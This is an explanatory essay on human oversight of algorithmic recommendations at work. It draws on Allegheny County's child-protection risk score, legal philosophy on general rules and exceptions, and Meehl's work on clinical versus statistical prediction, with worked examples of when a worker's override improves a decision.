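# Workers who can question algorithmic recommendations: general rules, particular cases and human oversight at work

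## What an algorithmic recommendation is and what the argument claims

An algorithmic recommendation is a score, ranking, label or proposed action that software gives to a person who formally makes the decision. For example, a radiologist may see a flag on a scan, a recruiter may see a ranked list of applicants, and a social worker may see a risk score for a family. A common argument holds that formally making the decision gives humans little control unless the worker can question the software's output, interpret it in light of the case, and overrule it.

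Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a well-documented example. A call screener answers a hotline and hears that a child may be neglected. The screener has the caller's account and county records on the children and adults involved, which contain hundreds of data elements according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Since August 2016, the screener has also had a score from 1 to 20, which a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes from those records. The screener must then decide whether to send an investigator or close the report. State law allows this choice only for less severe allegations, and reports of abuse or severe neglect are always investigated, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that the office makes more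 than 80 of these decisions a day.

### From a family's records to a number

The number depends on choices people made before the call, even though it looks like a measurement. They chose what to predict, which data to use, what model to fit, where to set thresholds and what to show on the screen. These choices are the tool's designer assumptions.

The model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. County records show this outcome, but they don't show whether a child is truly suffering maltreatment. The tool's developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), concede in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the true rates of maltreatment are very difficult or impossible to determine. An outcome that stands in for the one people care about is a proxy target. The first version of the tool had a second proxy, whether someone would report the child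 again after the county had closed a report. The developers dropped it, partly because a custody dispute can produce many calls about the same family.

The developers acknowledge that removal has a weakness too. The child-protection system decides on removals, so the model may be predicting the system's response and missing the underlying danger. To check, the developers compared scores with hospital records. The odds of an injury-related hospital encounter were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. This is some reassurance, although the ratio was lower for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nonetheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A screener who takes that description literally will read the score as an estimate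 of harm, which the model was not trained to predict.

Algorithms often predict a proxy when the outcome of interest is hard to record. The same county scores people who seek housing services, and *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes the three models behind that score. They predict whether, within a year, a person will have a jail stay, a publicly funded admission for psychiatric or other behavioral-health care, or four or more publicly funded emergency-room events. The housing office presumably wants to know who most needs a home, which these models don't predict directly.

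The choice of data depends partly on what is available. For the second version of the screening tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues used child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. They left out public benefit records and most of the behavioral health fields because the way agencies recorded them had changed over time. They trained and tested the model on 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated, all from reports between 2010 and 2014. Unlike the first version, the second also used the allegation, which is what the caller had said was happening.

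The team then compared several statistical methods and chose LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors which add little. It kept 126 of 451 variables. The resulting model ranks a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The ACLU found that when the developers documented the first version, they called their cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary".

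The model produces a probability for each child. The developers sorted these probabilities into twenty bands, each holding 5 percent of the older records, so a score of 20 means the top 5 percent. Fewer than half of the children with that score are removed, the ACLU notes, so a top score does not mean that removal is likely. County policy then attaches actions to the bands. When a score is 18 or higher and there is a child under 16, the software selects "investigate" by default. When scores are 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it selects "close". In 2019 this low-risk rule was narrower, covering only scores under 11 and children of at least twelve. It did not apply to a report about a nine-year-old with a score of 12, but the software now selects "close" for that report, even if nothing about the family has changed. Criminal justice tools also turn probabilities into categories,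 such as "low", "medium" and "high". Legal or theoretical considerations usually do not drive the designers' choice of categories, according to *Forks Over Knives* (2020).

The display comes last, and it can leave out a lot. The ACLU describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The allegation concerns the five-year-old. Because the tool uses the highest score in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk" label for the whole family and no number. The tool in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, instead lists every child's score, emphasizes the highest, and charts how often children at each level enter foster care. With that screen, a worker could see that the five-year-old has the lowest score in the household.

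### Rules, learned models and agents

Software can also base recommendations on hand-written rules, where experts decide in advance which factors count and how much. Most child welfare agencies that use risk assessment still work this way. About two thirds of US states have a version of a checklist system called Structured Decision Making, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. A worker can read every criterion on such a form, but the criteria may still fit families badly. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared scores from another widely used form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, with the notes of caseworkers who used it, and found that the scores did not reflect the family risk described in the notes.

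In a learned model, such as the Allegheny tool, designers choose the target and the data, and a statistical procedure calculates each factor's weight from past cases. The appeal of such models is their accuracy. In a California comparison that the county cites, 74.9 percent of the children whom a learned model placed in its riskiest 7 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group from Structured Decision Making. However, the worker can no longer reconstruct the result by reading a form.

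Language-model agents carry out whole tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that selects the next action itself within some stage of the work, a choice that a person made when using earlier software. After a case arrives, the software makes many intermediate choices and gives the worker a finished product, such as a data analysis or a draft report. General assumptions remain in the training, the instructions and the available tools, but they are harder to locate. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent came with public code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Office software may differ, but missing records of this kind could make things difficult for someone who must sign off on the result.

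### Using a recommendation and working under one

How much a worker can do about a doubtful output depends on the software's role in the job. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors treated the software as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves. The bankers had to explain loan denials that an automated system had issued. Workers in the management group, which ranged from restaurant-style shift work to recruiting, were expected to follow the software and had to justify departing from it.

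Unlike the doctors, who use recommendations, the shift workers are subject to them. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. One warehouse worker in Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* described software that times each task and each trip to the bathroom, at a company where workers who fall behind are commonly dismissed. A worker in that position who questions the software is questioning a judgment about themselves.

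The same technology can serve either purpose. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, also spoke to call-center agents in India who received live prompts on how to handle customers. Some employers told agents to treat the prompts as suggestions, and others expected them to comply in all but extreme circumstances. Allegheny's tool combines both arrangements in one office. Under the 2019 policy, screeners had full discretion to depart from the score in 72 percent of referrals. In another 24 percent, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor who disagreed had to write down why. By the criterion of Lee and colleagues, the arrangement for that second group comes close to management by software.

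A decision aid informs a person who decides, whereas under full automation the output takes effect by itself. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that letting software act on its own suggestions is a separate decision by the organization, which the technology doesn't force. Allegheny's "auto screen-in" was only a default, despite its name, and staff agreed with it 61 percent of the time between late 2016 and late 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Conversely, if a clerk approves every output, a nominal decision aid is in practice full automation, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats such cases as solely automated.

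### Two ways to get it wrong

A worker with a recommendation can go wrong by accepting a bad one or by rejecting a good one.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The worker follows it** | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| **The worker departs from it** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, wisely or not. Deference means adopting the machine's answer without an independent reason. It leads to over-reliance only when the answer is wrong, so a deferential worker can appear to do excellent work for months while the machine's answers are right.

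We can't tell which box a worker is in from the number of overrides alone. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 80 right. A worker who overrides only the 20 mistakes makes 100 correct decisions. A colleague who also overrides 20, but picks sound recommendations, makes only 60 and would have done better by accepting them all. For the same reason, Allegheny's 61 percent figure cannot by itself show whether staff relied on the tool too much or too little.

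The table is hard to fill in for real cases. If a screener closes a report, no investigator visits, and the county may never learn what a visit would have found. If the county does investigate and a court later removes the child, the removal is still only the proxy.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for workers who can question their software runs as follows.

1. Recommendations rest on general assumptions that people fixed in advance.
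2. Some cases have features that those assumptions miss and that the worker can see.
3. Acting on those features improves decisions on balance.
4. Workers will question recommendations when they should.
5. Employers and the law can secure the conditions for such questioning.

The conclusion is that a human in the process gives real control only where the worker can question the output.

Every premise is disputed. The first fits a hotline score well but an agent less well, because an agent makes many of its choices after seeing the case. It also applies to people, since an experienced screener brings general assumptions to each call. The first premise therefore favors the human only when combined with the second.

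The second premise concerns case-specific information, the facts that the worker has and the system lacks. Two bankers told Lee and colleagues about customers who went bankrupt after a medical-insurance event or a natural disaster, which the loan system did not seem to consider. Similarly, Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions that they explained departures from a score by pointing to the algorithm's lack of contextual knowledge. Wildeman's word for this is "rationalized", and a skeptic will object that workers can cite context to justify a decision they had already reached on other grounds.

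Even real information can mislead a worker, and most of the opposition to the third premise concerns this point. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a large literature on bias and error in human judgment. It also reports that before the tool arrived, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) provides experimental evidence that scores help. In a randomized evaluation in another Pennsylvania county, giving supervisors a score reduced later maltreatment referrals. That result measures the effect of access to the score, so it leaves open whether supervisors did better or worse when they went against it.

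The fourth premise is open to doubt because workers may rely on recommendations too much or too little. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the software has made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending", a feeling likely to lead to over-reliance. But Wildeman's caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and rarely changed a decision to match a score, so under-reliance is also possible.

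On the fifth point, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, is cautiously hopeful. It warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and says in a 2026 checklist that how well oversight works depends on its design and implementation. Employers may not pay for good design, however. Partnership on AI traces workers' freedom to disagree to the business model, and a company that keeps costs low with interchangeable, briefly trained staff has little reason to want their judgment.

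The conclusion is also limited to what human control requires, and leaves open whether human control is worth having in a given job. Someone who rejects the third premise can still accept the conclusion and take it as a reason to automate the decision.

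## Why general rules miss particular cases

The argument's first two premises, about assumptions fixed in advance and what workers can see beyond them, are claims about general rules. Philosophers and legal scholars developed both claims about laws long before anyone applied them to software, and most of what they found also applies to risk scores. Some of it counts against giving workers discretion, meaning the freedom to decide a case differently from the rule or recommendation.

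### Why lawmakers leave gaps

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how justice and equity, which means not insisting on the letter of the law, can both be good if they differ. He answers that equity corrects legal justice. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is correct, so they write what holds in most cases, knowing it won't hold in all. Aristotle attributes this to the variety of human action, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. When an exception arises, he thinks whoever applies the law should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Builders on Lesbos similarly measured with a strip of lead that bent to the shape of each stone.

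Aristotle's test restrains the person who applies it. A call screener in Allegheny County who used it would ask what the county would have wanted for this family, which may not be what the screener wants.

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, doubted that lawmakers always had an intention about the case at hand. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues that rule-makers work under two handicaps. The first is ignorance of fact, since they can't list every combination of circumstances that the future will bring. He calls the second "indeterminacy of aim". Suppose a town council bans vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful and quiet, with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council never decided whether to give up some of that quiet for children's fun, because nobody thought of the question.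 Someone now has to decide, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

Hart calls this lasting possibility of doubt "open texture". Better drafting can reduce it but can't remove it, because rules of interpretation are also general and need interpreting themselves. Officials can instead fix the definitions in advance, but then they settle future cases "in the dark", without knowing what those cases will involve.

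Hart's point complicates the second premise, that workers supply missing facts. In the toy-car case, everyone at the park gate has the facts, but no one has decided what the town wants. A worker who overrides a recommendation may be supplying a missing fact or making policy, and an employer could reasonably welcome the first but object to the second.

Hart also explains when a general rule is enough. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances, such as self-defense, would change our view of the act, and we can name most of them. But the precautions that reasonable care requires vary so much that the law states only a loose standard and leaves the details to be settled later. By the same reasoning, a hospital can have a flat rule that nurses check a patient's identity before giving a drug, but it can hardly write one for deciding which patient most needs the last bed.

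### Rules that cover too much and too little

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer offers a useful vocabulary for describing rules that fail in particular cases. He says a rule joins a factual condition (this is a vehicle) to a result (it stays out), and has a justification, which is the goal the rule is meant to serve. Gillette, in *Rules and Reversibility*, uses Schauer's terms and describes the link between condition and justification as probabilistic, meaning that we expect the rule to serve its goal in a substantial majority of cases.

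A general rule can fail in particular cases in two ways. It is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that its purpose does cover. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*, illustrates under-inclusion with the drinking age. A ban on drinking under 21 does nothing about older people who can't drink responsibly. The ban is presumably also over-inclusive, since some twenty-year-olds can drink responsibly.

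If the rule against vehicles in the park exists to keep the park quiet, it is over-inclusive because it bans a nearly silent electric car and under-inclusive because it allows a portable loudspeaker. The best-known test case comes from Lon Fuller's 1958 debate with Hart, which Schauer (2008) revisits in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, yet keeping it out seems pointless.

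Schauer thinks Fuller had a better example, because one could quibble that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. In it, a railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger is asleep by any definition, so the rule clearly applies and gives the wrong result. Vague wording therefore can't be the whole problem.

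Whether a result is wrong depends on the rule's purpose, and people disagree about the purpose of even a simple rule like the ban on vehicles in the park. Hart took the aim to be peace and quiet. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) sets out a different reading, in which the rule doesn't cover the memorial truck because it poses no comparable risk. If the aim is safety, the ban should cover the silent car, and the loudspeaker is irrelevant. A worker therefore has to know a rule's purpose before calling a case an exception.

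Suppose a hospital hiring ward nurses screens out everyone with a gap of more than six months in paid employment. Its stated reason is that nurses need recent practice. One applicant spent the past eight months volunteering in a field hospital. The rule excludes this nurse, who has had more recent practice than most, so it is over-inclusive. Another applicant passes after six years of steady employment, all of it in a billing office, so the rule is also under-inclusive. A recruiter who reads both applications can see both mistakes. But if the hospital's real purpose was to cut 900 applications down to a number that one person can read, the rule serves that purpose.

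How freely the recruiter may correct the mistakes depends on what Schauer calls entrenchment. A generalization is a rule, in this sense, when people follow it even where they can see that it doesn't serve its justification, or, in the phrase DeCew quotes, in the face of "recalcitrant experience". If the recruiter may admit anyone who seems well practiced, the six-month limit is only advice. Entrenchment comes in degrees. A hospital could let recruiters make exceptions freely, ask them for written reasons, or forbid exceptions altogether.

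### Plans and front-line officials

Instructions for doing a job have a similar problem. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, described watching first-time users struggle with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The system's designers had assumed a plan for each copying job, and the machine matched users' actions to the steps in that plan. It could detect only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button, so when users misunderstood an instruction, it could go on to the next one without detecting the mistake.

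Suchman concluded that plans are a resource for action but don't determine it. A canoeist may plan a route down the rapids, but once in the water handles the current by skill, and the plan has succeeded if it puts the canoe in a good starting position. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on Suchman in discussing why software has trouble grading people's work. Except for very simple tasks, nobody can list in advance every way of doing a task properly.

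Police officers, teachers, judges and social workers apply government policy to individual people. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions are in effect the policy. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, give the example of police who don't ticket drivers slightly over the speed limit and thereby raise it. Some of this discretion is unavoidable. Zacka (2018), who spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States, describes directives that are often vague, ambiguous and conflicting by the time they reach front-line staff, who have to decide what they mean while clients wait.

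### Software that applies the boundary it has

Alkhatib and Bernstein extend Lipsky's idea to software that makes decisions about people. Their central claim is that an official who meets a strange case can rethink what the rule means before deciding, while a trained classifier sorts the case using a boundary derived from past data. That boundary changes only afterwards, if someone complains or supplies new examples.

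After mothers protested in 2008 about action against their breastfeeding photographs, Facebook made an exception for such pictures in its nudity policy. Its moderators then came across photographs in which the baby wasn't feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. As each kind of picture arrived, they had to work out what the exception was for. A classifier would instead have sorted the pictures at once by their resemblance to older ones.

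YouTube's software made both kinds of error that Schauer describes. The company withholds advertising from sexually suggestive videos, and its classifier flagged videos with words such as "transgender" in the title. When the creators removed the word and changed nothing else, the advertising came back. The software also let through cartoons in which a dentist tortures Peppa Pig, and some videos of this type reached YouTube's service for children.

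Alkhatib and Bernstein's workplace example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Quality-control software compares each answer with other workers' answers or with a stored correct one, and clients can refuse to pay for answers that don't match. An unusual answer may be careless or it may be the best one, and the comparison doesn't show which. A factory foreman could have looked at the work itself. On this platform, the worker who goes unpaid has the case-specific information but no part in the decision.

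Alkhatib and Bernstein think more data would not help much, because the cases that go wrong tend to involve rare combinations of traits, and even a dataset a hundred times larger might contain only one more example. Sixteen yes-or-no facts about a family, for example, can combine in 65,536 ways, which is more than the 45,801 records behind the second version of Allegheny's screening tool. A simple regression doesn't need data on every combination, because each fact adds its own fixed amount to the score whatever the other facts are. That may be accurate enough for most families, but it is still a general assumption.

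The comparison slightly overstates the official's advantage. Officials can apply a rule out of habit, without the reflection that Alkhatib and Bernstein describe, and then they are no better placed than the classifier to judge a particular case.

### Where a learned model still contains rules

A learned model can also miss particular cases, even though nobody writes a rule such as "reject if the gap exceeds six months". Suppose the hospital drops its six-month limit and trains a model on the records of nurses it has hired. The model can weigh a gap against dozens of other facts, and it may well reject fewer good applicants. But its designers still have to make assumptions, and four of these work like general rules.

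| Choice | What the hospital settles in advance | Whom it can misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | The model predicts whether a nurse will stay for a year | An outstanding nurse who is likely to move away after ten months |
| **Categories** | The form offers "resigned", "dismissed", "laid off" and "other" as reasons for leaving a job | A nurse who resigned after reporting unsafe staffing |
| **Threshold** | Applicants with a score of 60 or more get an interview | A nurse with 59, who hardly differs from one with 60 |
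| **Permitted actions** | The software recommends "interview" or "reject" | A nurse whose file raises a question that one phone call would settle |

The software computes a score *s*(*x*) from everything in an applicant's record, *x*, and recommends an interview when *s*(*x*) ≥ 60. Two applicants with the same *x* get the same recommendation, however much they differ in other ways. No improvement to the formula for *s* can account for those differences, because *x* doesn't include them.

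The four choices need different remedies. The hospital can fix a category by adding a field to the form, but extra fields won't fix a proxy target such as staying a year if the ward needs skill. With the threshold, the recruiter who interviews the nurse who scored 59 may have no information beyond what the model used. That recruiter is deciding how many people the hospital should interview, which is the kind of choice Hart described.

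A score becomes a rule in Schauer's sense when the organization attaches consequences to departing from it. If staff may freely ignore the score, it isn't a rule, however rigid the model behind it. Allegheny attaches a mild consequence by requiring supervisors to write down why they reject a default.

### Where the discretion goes

Alkhatib and Bernstein admit that their theory offers little for situations where an official and an algorithm conflict. Pääkkönen and colleagues address that gap with the work of Michel Crozier, a French sociologist who published a study of two rigid organizations in 1964. In one, a state-owned industrial monopoly, rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could fix the machines, so they decided how and when to do it, which gave them power that the formal hierarchy did not. The other, a Parisian clerical agency, responded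 to each crisis by enforcing its rules more strictly, which lowered morale further.

Crozier concluded that strict rules leave discretion in place but move it to whoever can deal with the remaining uncertainty. Pääkkönen and colleagues find the same thing with software. In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing using a standard survey, and the ranking left no room for judgment. But staff at different agencies recorded the answers differently, influenced by an applicant's attitude and by their own ideas of how the system should work. Workers on Mechanical Turk can't override the quality checks either, so they privately trade advice about which answers will pass. In American criminal courts, judges kept control over what a risk score means as evidence.

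If Crozier is right, people who argue for workers who can question an output may be looking for discretion in the wrong place. A recruiter with the formal power to decide may have little real discretion, while a clerk who chooses between "resigned" and "other" has a good deal that no one checks. The theory doesn't imply that people use this hidden discretion well. The maintenance workers used theirs as leverage, and the Los Angeles agencies judged the same applicants differently. These examples also don't show how common the pattern is, since Pääkkönen and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

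### The case for sticking to the rule

Schauer explains how rules can produce bad results, but still defends them. Schauer argues that accepting a bad result is sometimes necessary to stop judges, bureaucrats or police officers from rewriting a rule whenever they think, "perhaps mistakenly", that they know better. Schauer can accept that the sleeping passenger has done no harm and still defend the rule, because whoever decides which cases are exceptions also makes mistakes.

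Suppose the hospital's rule gives the right answer for 90 out of 100 applicants. Recruiters who may depart from it correct six of the ten mistakes, but they also wrongly make exceptions for eight applicants the rule had judged correctly. The hospital now makes 88 correct decisions. Each recruiter can point to real cases that the rule missed, but the hospital would have done better with no exceptions. The first two premises don't establish whether real workers resemble these recruiters, which is an empirical question.

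Hart suggested that any legal rule is open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, replies that law doesn't have to be this way, since a legal system can allow such exceptions or refuse them. Schauer (1988) had already argued in *Formalism* that a rule's wording can restrict the person who applies it, and sometimes should. An employer can also allow or refuse exceptions to its rules, so the fact that a rule misses some cases doesn't show that workers must be free to depart from it without a further argument about who makes better decisions.

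Predictability matters as well, and Hart agreed that people need rules they can safely apply to themselves without asking an official. A nurse considering eight months of volunteering abroad would want to know how it will affect later job applications. Under the six-month rule, the nurse can easily find out, though the answer is unwelcome. If recruiters use their judgment instead, the effect depends on which recruiter reads the application.

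Rules can also protect people from prejudice. Alkhatib and Bernstein, who are generally sympathetic to officials, acknowledge that front-line staff have been "agents of immense prejudice and discrimination". They also cite research that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so even without ill will, a teacher who waives a course requirement for any student who asks may favor men. A recruiter who listens to everyone who phones about a gap could do the same. But this protection depends on who writes the rules. One of Alkhatib and Bernstein's examples of prejudice is a set of written insurance guidelines that treated racially integrated neighborhoods as less safe than white ones.

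Schauer agrees that rules miss cases and that the person on the spot can sometimes tell when they do, so these objections do not challenge the first two premises. The argument then depends almost entirely on the third premise, that acting on what a rule misses improves decisions on balance.

### Software that reads the particulars

Language models pose a newer challenge to the second premise. Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote about software that sorts cases by a boundary fixed in training. Flügge et al. (2021) read them as arguing that the algorithm itself should have the characteristics of a street-level bureaucrat, and language models have gone a long way in that direction. Given the two nurses' application letters and the reason for the six-month rule, a language model can identify that the field hospital job, unlike the billing office job, provides recent practice. It can do so before making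 a recommendation, which removes most of the delay that Alkhatib and Bernstein complained about. In 2019 they wrote that algorithms might one day take over officials' roles if they could reflect on a case's novelty before deciding, but they saw no sign of this in machine learning.

This removes much of the trouble with categories. A nurse who resigned after reporting unsafe staffing no longer has to fit one of four listed reasons, because the nurse can explain why in the letter. If workers were valuable only because they could read what the form left out, they are less valuable now.

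A language model can't use facts that nobody typed in. A call screener may notice that a caller hesitates, or that a child in the background has gone quiet, but not record it in the notes. Questions from the model help when the person answering knows what is relevant.

Software that reads applications more closely also still pursues the objective the employer set. If the hospital asks for nurses who will stay a year, the software may find a sentence in an applicant's letter about a partner's new job in another city and mark the applicant down. Closer reading then makes the software better at pursuing the wrong objective.

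The model also has default leanings from its training, which settle questions that the instructions and the letter leave open, such as how much volunteer work should count. Recruiters have leanings too, but theirs differ. If forty hospitals use the same model, an applicant whom it undervalues may be rejected by all of them.

AI developers now rely less on lists of rules. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with an explanation of the reasons for the behavior it wants from its models, though it kept firm rules for certain high-stakes cases. OpenAI took a similar step in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It organized its guidance around five values and cut much of the detailed advice on style, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgment in cases that instructions don't cover. This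 approach resembles Aristotle's remedy, in which whoever applies a rule knows its purpose and fills in what the lawmaker left out. Both companies also kept some firm limits, which fits Hart's view that fixed rules suit acts that few circumstances can excuse.

None of this gives the recruiter more discretion. The recommendation now accounts for exceptions before the recruiter sees it, and to question it the recruiter has to find out which purpose it serves and which facts it is based on.

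### The claim to judgment as an individual

The argument so far has been that attending to particular cases produces better decisions. Some people think organizations owe us this attention even when it doesn't. If a hospital rejects a nurse because nurses with gaps in their work history tend to leave, the nurse could complain, even if the statistics are right, that the hospital judged a group and never looked at the applicant.

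Alkhatib and Bernstein similarly argue that societies insist on trials largely because a case may have relevant features that no one could encode or foresee, and that case law lets people argue that their circumstances are different. This is still mostly an argument about avoiding mistakes, whereas the nurse's complaint would still be valid even if a closer look turned up nothing new.

Schauer's book about profiling defends general rules. *FindLaw's Can Stereotyping and Profiling Ever Be Good Things*, a review of the book, describes the practical difficulties of deciding every case on its merits. A perfectly just ruler who resolved every hard question that way would be wonderful, but such people are rare, judging each case separately is expensive, and knowing the outcome in advance is valuable.

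There is also a difficulty in principle, because individual judgment relies on generalizations too. A recruiter who forgives the eight-month gap believes that people who work in field hospitals keep up their skills. Like the six-month rule, this belief is usually true, but it is narrower and fits this applicant better. How much individual attention the nurse can reasonably demand therefore depends on how much is at stake and how much time and money a closer look would take.

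A more modest claim is that applicants are entitled to be heard before the decision. This avoids the difficulty because they can explain which generalizations don't fit them. But a language model can also process an explanation, so the entitlement requires a human decision-maker only if it matters in itself that a person makes the judgment.

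## When overriding a recommendation improves the decision

The argument's third premise is that acting on what a general rule misses improves decisions on balance. Psychologists have long tested a similar claim. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee will reoffend or how a patient will respond to treatment. A clinician can study the file, meet the person and form a judgment, or a clerk can put a few recorded facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

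In a 1996 preface in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a review of 136 later studies of this kind. No more than 5 percent of them favored the clinician.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predicting what an individual will do from group frequencies. He argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of doing so, because his own history determines whether he will. Meehl replied that a parole board has to decide without knowing the full history, and that it will make fewer mistakes over the years if it goes by the frequencies.

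### The broken leg

Meehl still thought that people should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose it gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that the professor broke a leg this morning. We should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and someone in a fresh cast almost certainly stays home. A recruiter's feeling that an applicant seemed restless is weaker evidence that the applicant will quit soon, because the recruiter may have misread the applicant and plenty of restless people keep their jobs for years.

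Meehl warned that people see broken legs too often. Clinicians who may overrule the formula for a good reason will find one in a great many files, and their mistakes can outweigh the few times they are right. The 136 studies don't settle whether this happens, since most compared a clinician alone with a formula alone. Workers who receive an algorithmic recommendation already have the formula's answer, so the relevant test is whether they can improve on it.

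### How much weight an impression deserves

A small calculation shows what determines the answer. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An auto-parts store uses software to forecast how many sets of brake pads it will sell next week. Actual sales are

*M* + *Z* + *U*

where *M* is the software's forecast, *Z* is the effect of things only the store manager can see, such as a garage closing across the street, and *U* is the effect of things nobody can see. The manager doesn't observe *Z* exactly, but forms an impression *S* = *Z* + *E*, where *E* is the manager's own error. *Z*, *E* and *U* each average zero and are unrelated to one another and to the forecast.

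We can measure the cost of each way of deciding by its average squared error. *U* adds the same amount whatever the manager does, so we can ignore it. If the manager accepts the forecast, the remaining error is *Z*, and the cost is var(*Z*), the variance of *Z*. If the manager adjusts the forecast by the full impression, *Z* drops out but *E* comes in, and the cost is var(*E*). The manager can also adjust by a fraction *w* of the impression, at a cost of

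(1 − *w*)² var(*Z*) + *w*² var(*E*).

This is lowest when *w* = var(*Z*) / (var(*Z*) + var(*E*)). This weight is close to 1 when the manager judges accurately and close to 0 when the manager is mostly guessing. The table gives the costs when var(*Z*) is 4.

| What the manager does | Cost if var(*E*) = 1 | Cost if var(*E*) = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the forecast | 4 | 4 |
| Adjusts by the full impression | 1 | 9 |
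| Adjusts by the best fraction | 0.8 | about 2.8 |

Suppose the manager's impression is that sales will run 5 sets above the forecast. The manager should add 4 sets to the forecast if the error variance of the impression is 1, but only about 1.5 if it is 9.

When the manager is a poor judge of sales, acting fully on their impressions more than doubles the cost, but ignoring them is also a mistake. Any positive weight less than twice the best one, which here means less than about 0.62, gives a better result than accepting the forecast. A worker with quite unreliable information can therefore help, provided they adjust the forecast cautiously.

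Someone who correctly combined the recommendation with their private information would never do worse on average than the algorithm, because they could always copy its recommendation. When people who see a recommendation do worse than the algorithm alone, they must be combining the two badly or pursuing some other goal.

The calculation assumes that the manager's impression concerns only what the software left out. In practice, impressions overlap with the data the software already uses. If cold weather raises demand for brake pads and the software already uses the forecast temperature, a manager who expects a busy week because of the cold and adds 5 sets has counted the cold twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes it central to a more general model of when advice helps or harms someone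 with private information.

### The break-even point for a yes-or-no decision

A recruiter can't reject an applicant by 30 percent. When the choice is yes or no, what matters is how often overrides are right and how much is at stake each way. Let *B* be the gain from correcting a wrong recommendation, *C* the loss from spoiling a right one, and *p* the share of overrides that are right. Overriding pays on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which we can rearrange as

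*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In the earlier hospital example, recruiters departed from the six-month rule 14 times and were right 6 times, or 43 percent of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the exceptions do harm. But if an exception only means interviewing a nurse whom the rule would have rejected, a bad one wastes an hour, while a good one may fill a vacancy. If the benefit of a good exception (*B*) is four times the harm of a bad one (*C*), the threshold falls to 20 percent and the same exceptions do more good than harm.

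An employer can't decide how much overriding to allow from accuracy figures alone. Someone also has to judge how serious each kind of mistake is, so people with the same figures may reasonably disagree about whether workers override too much.

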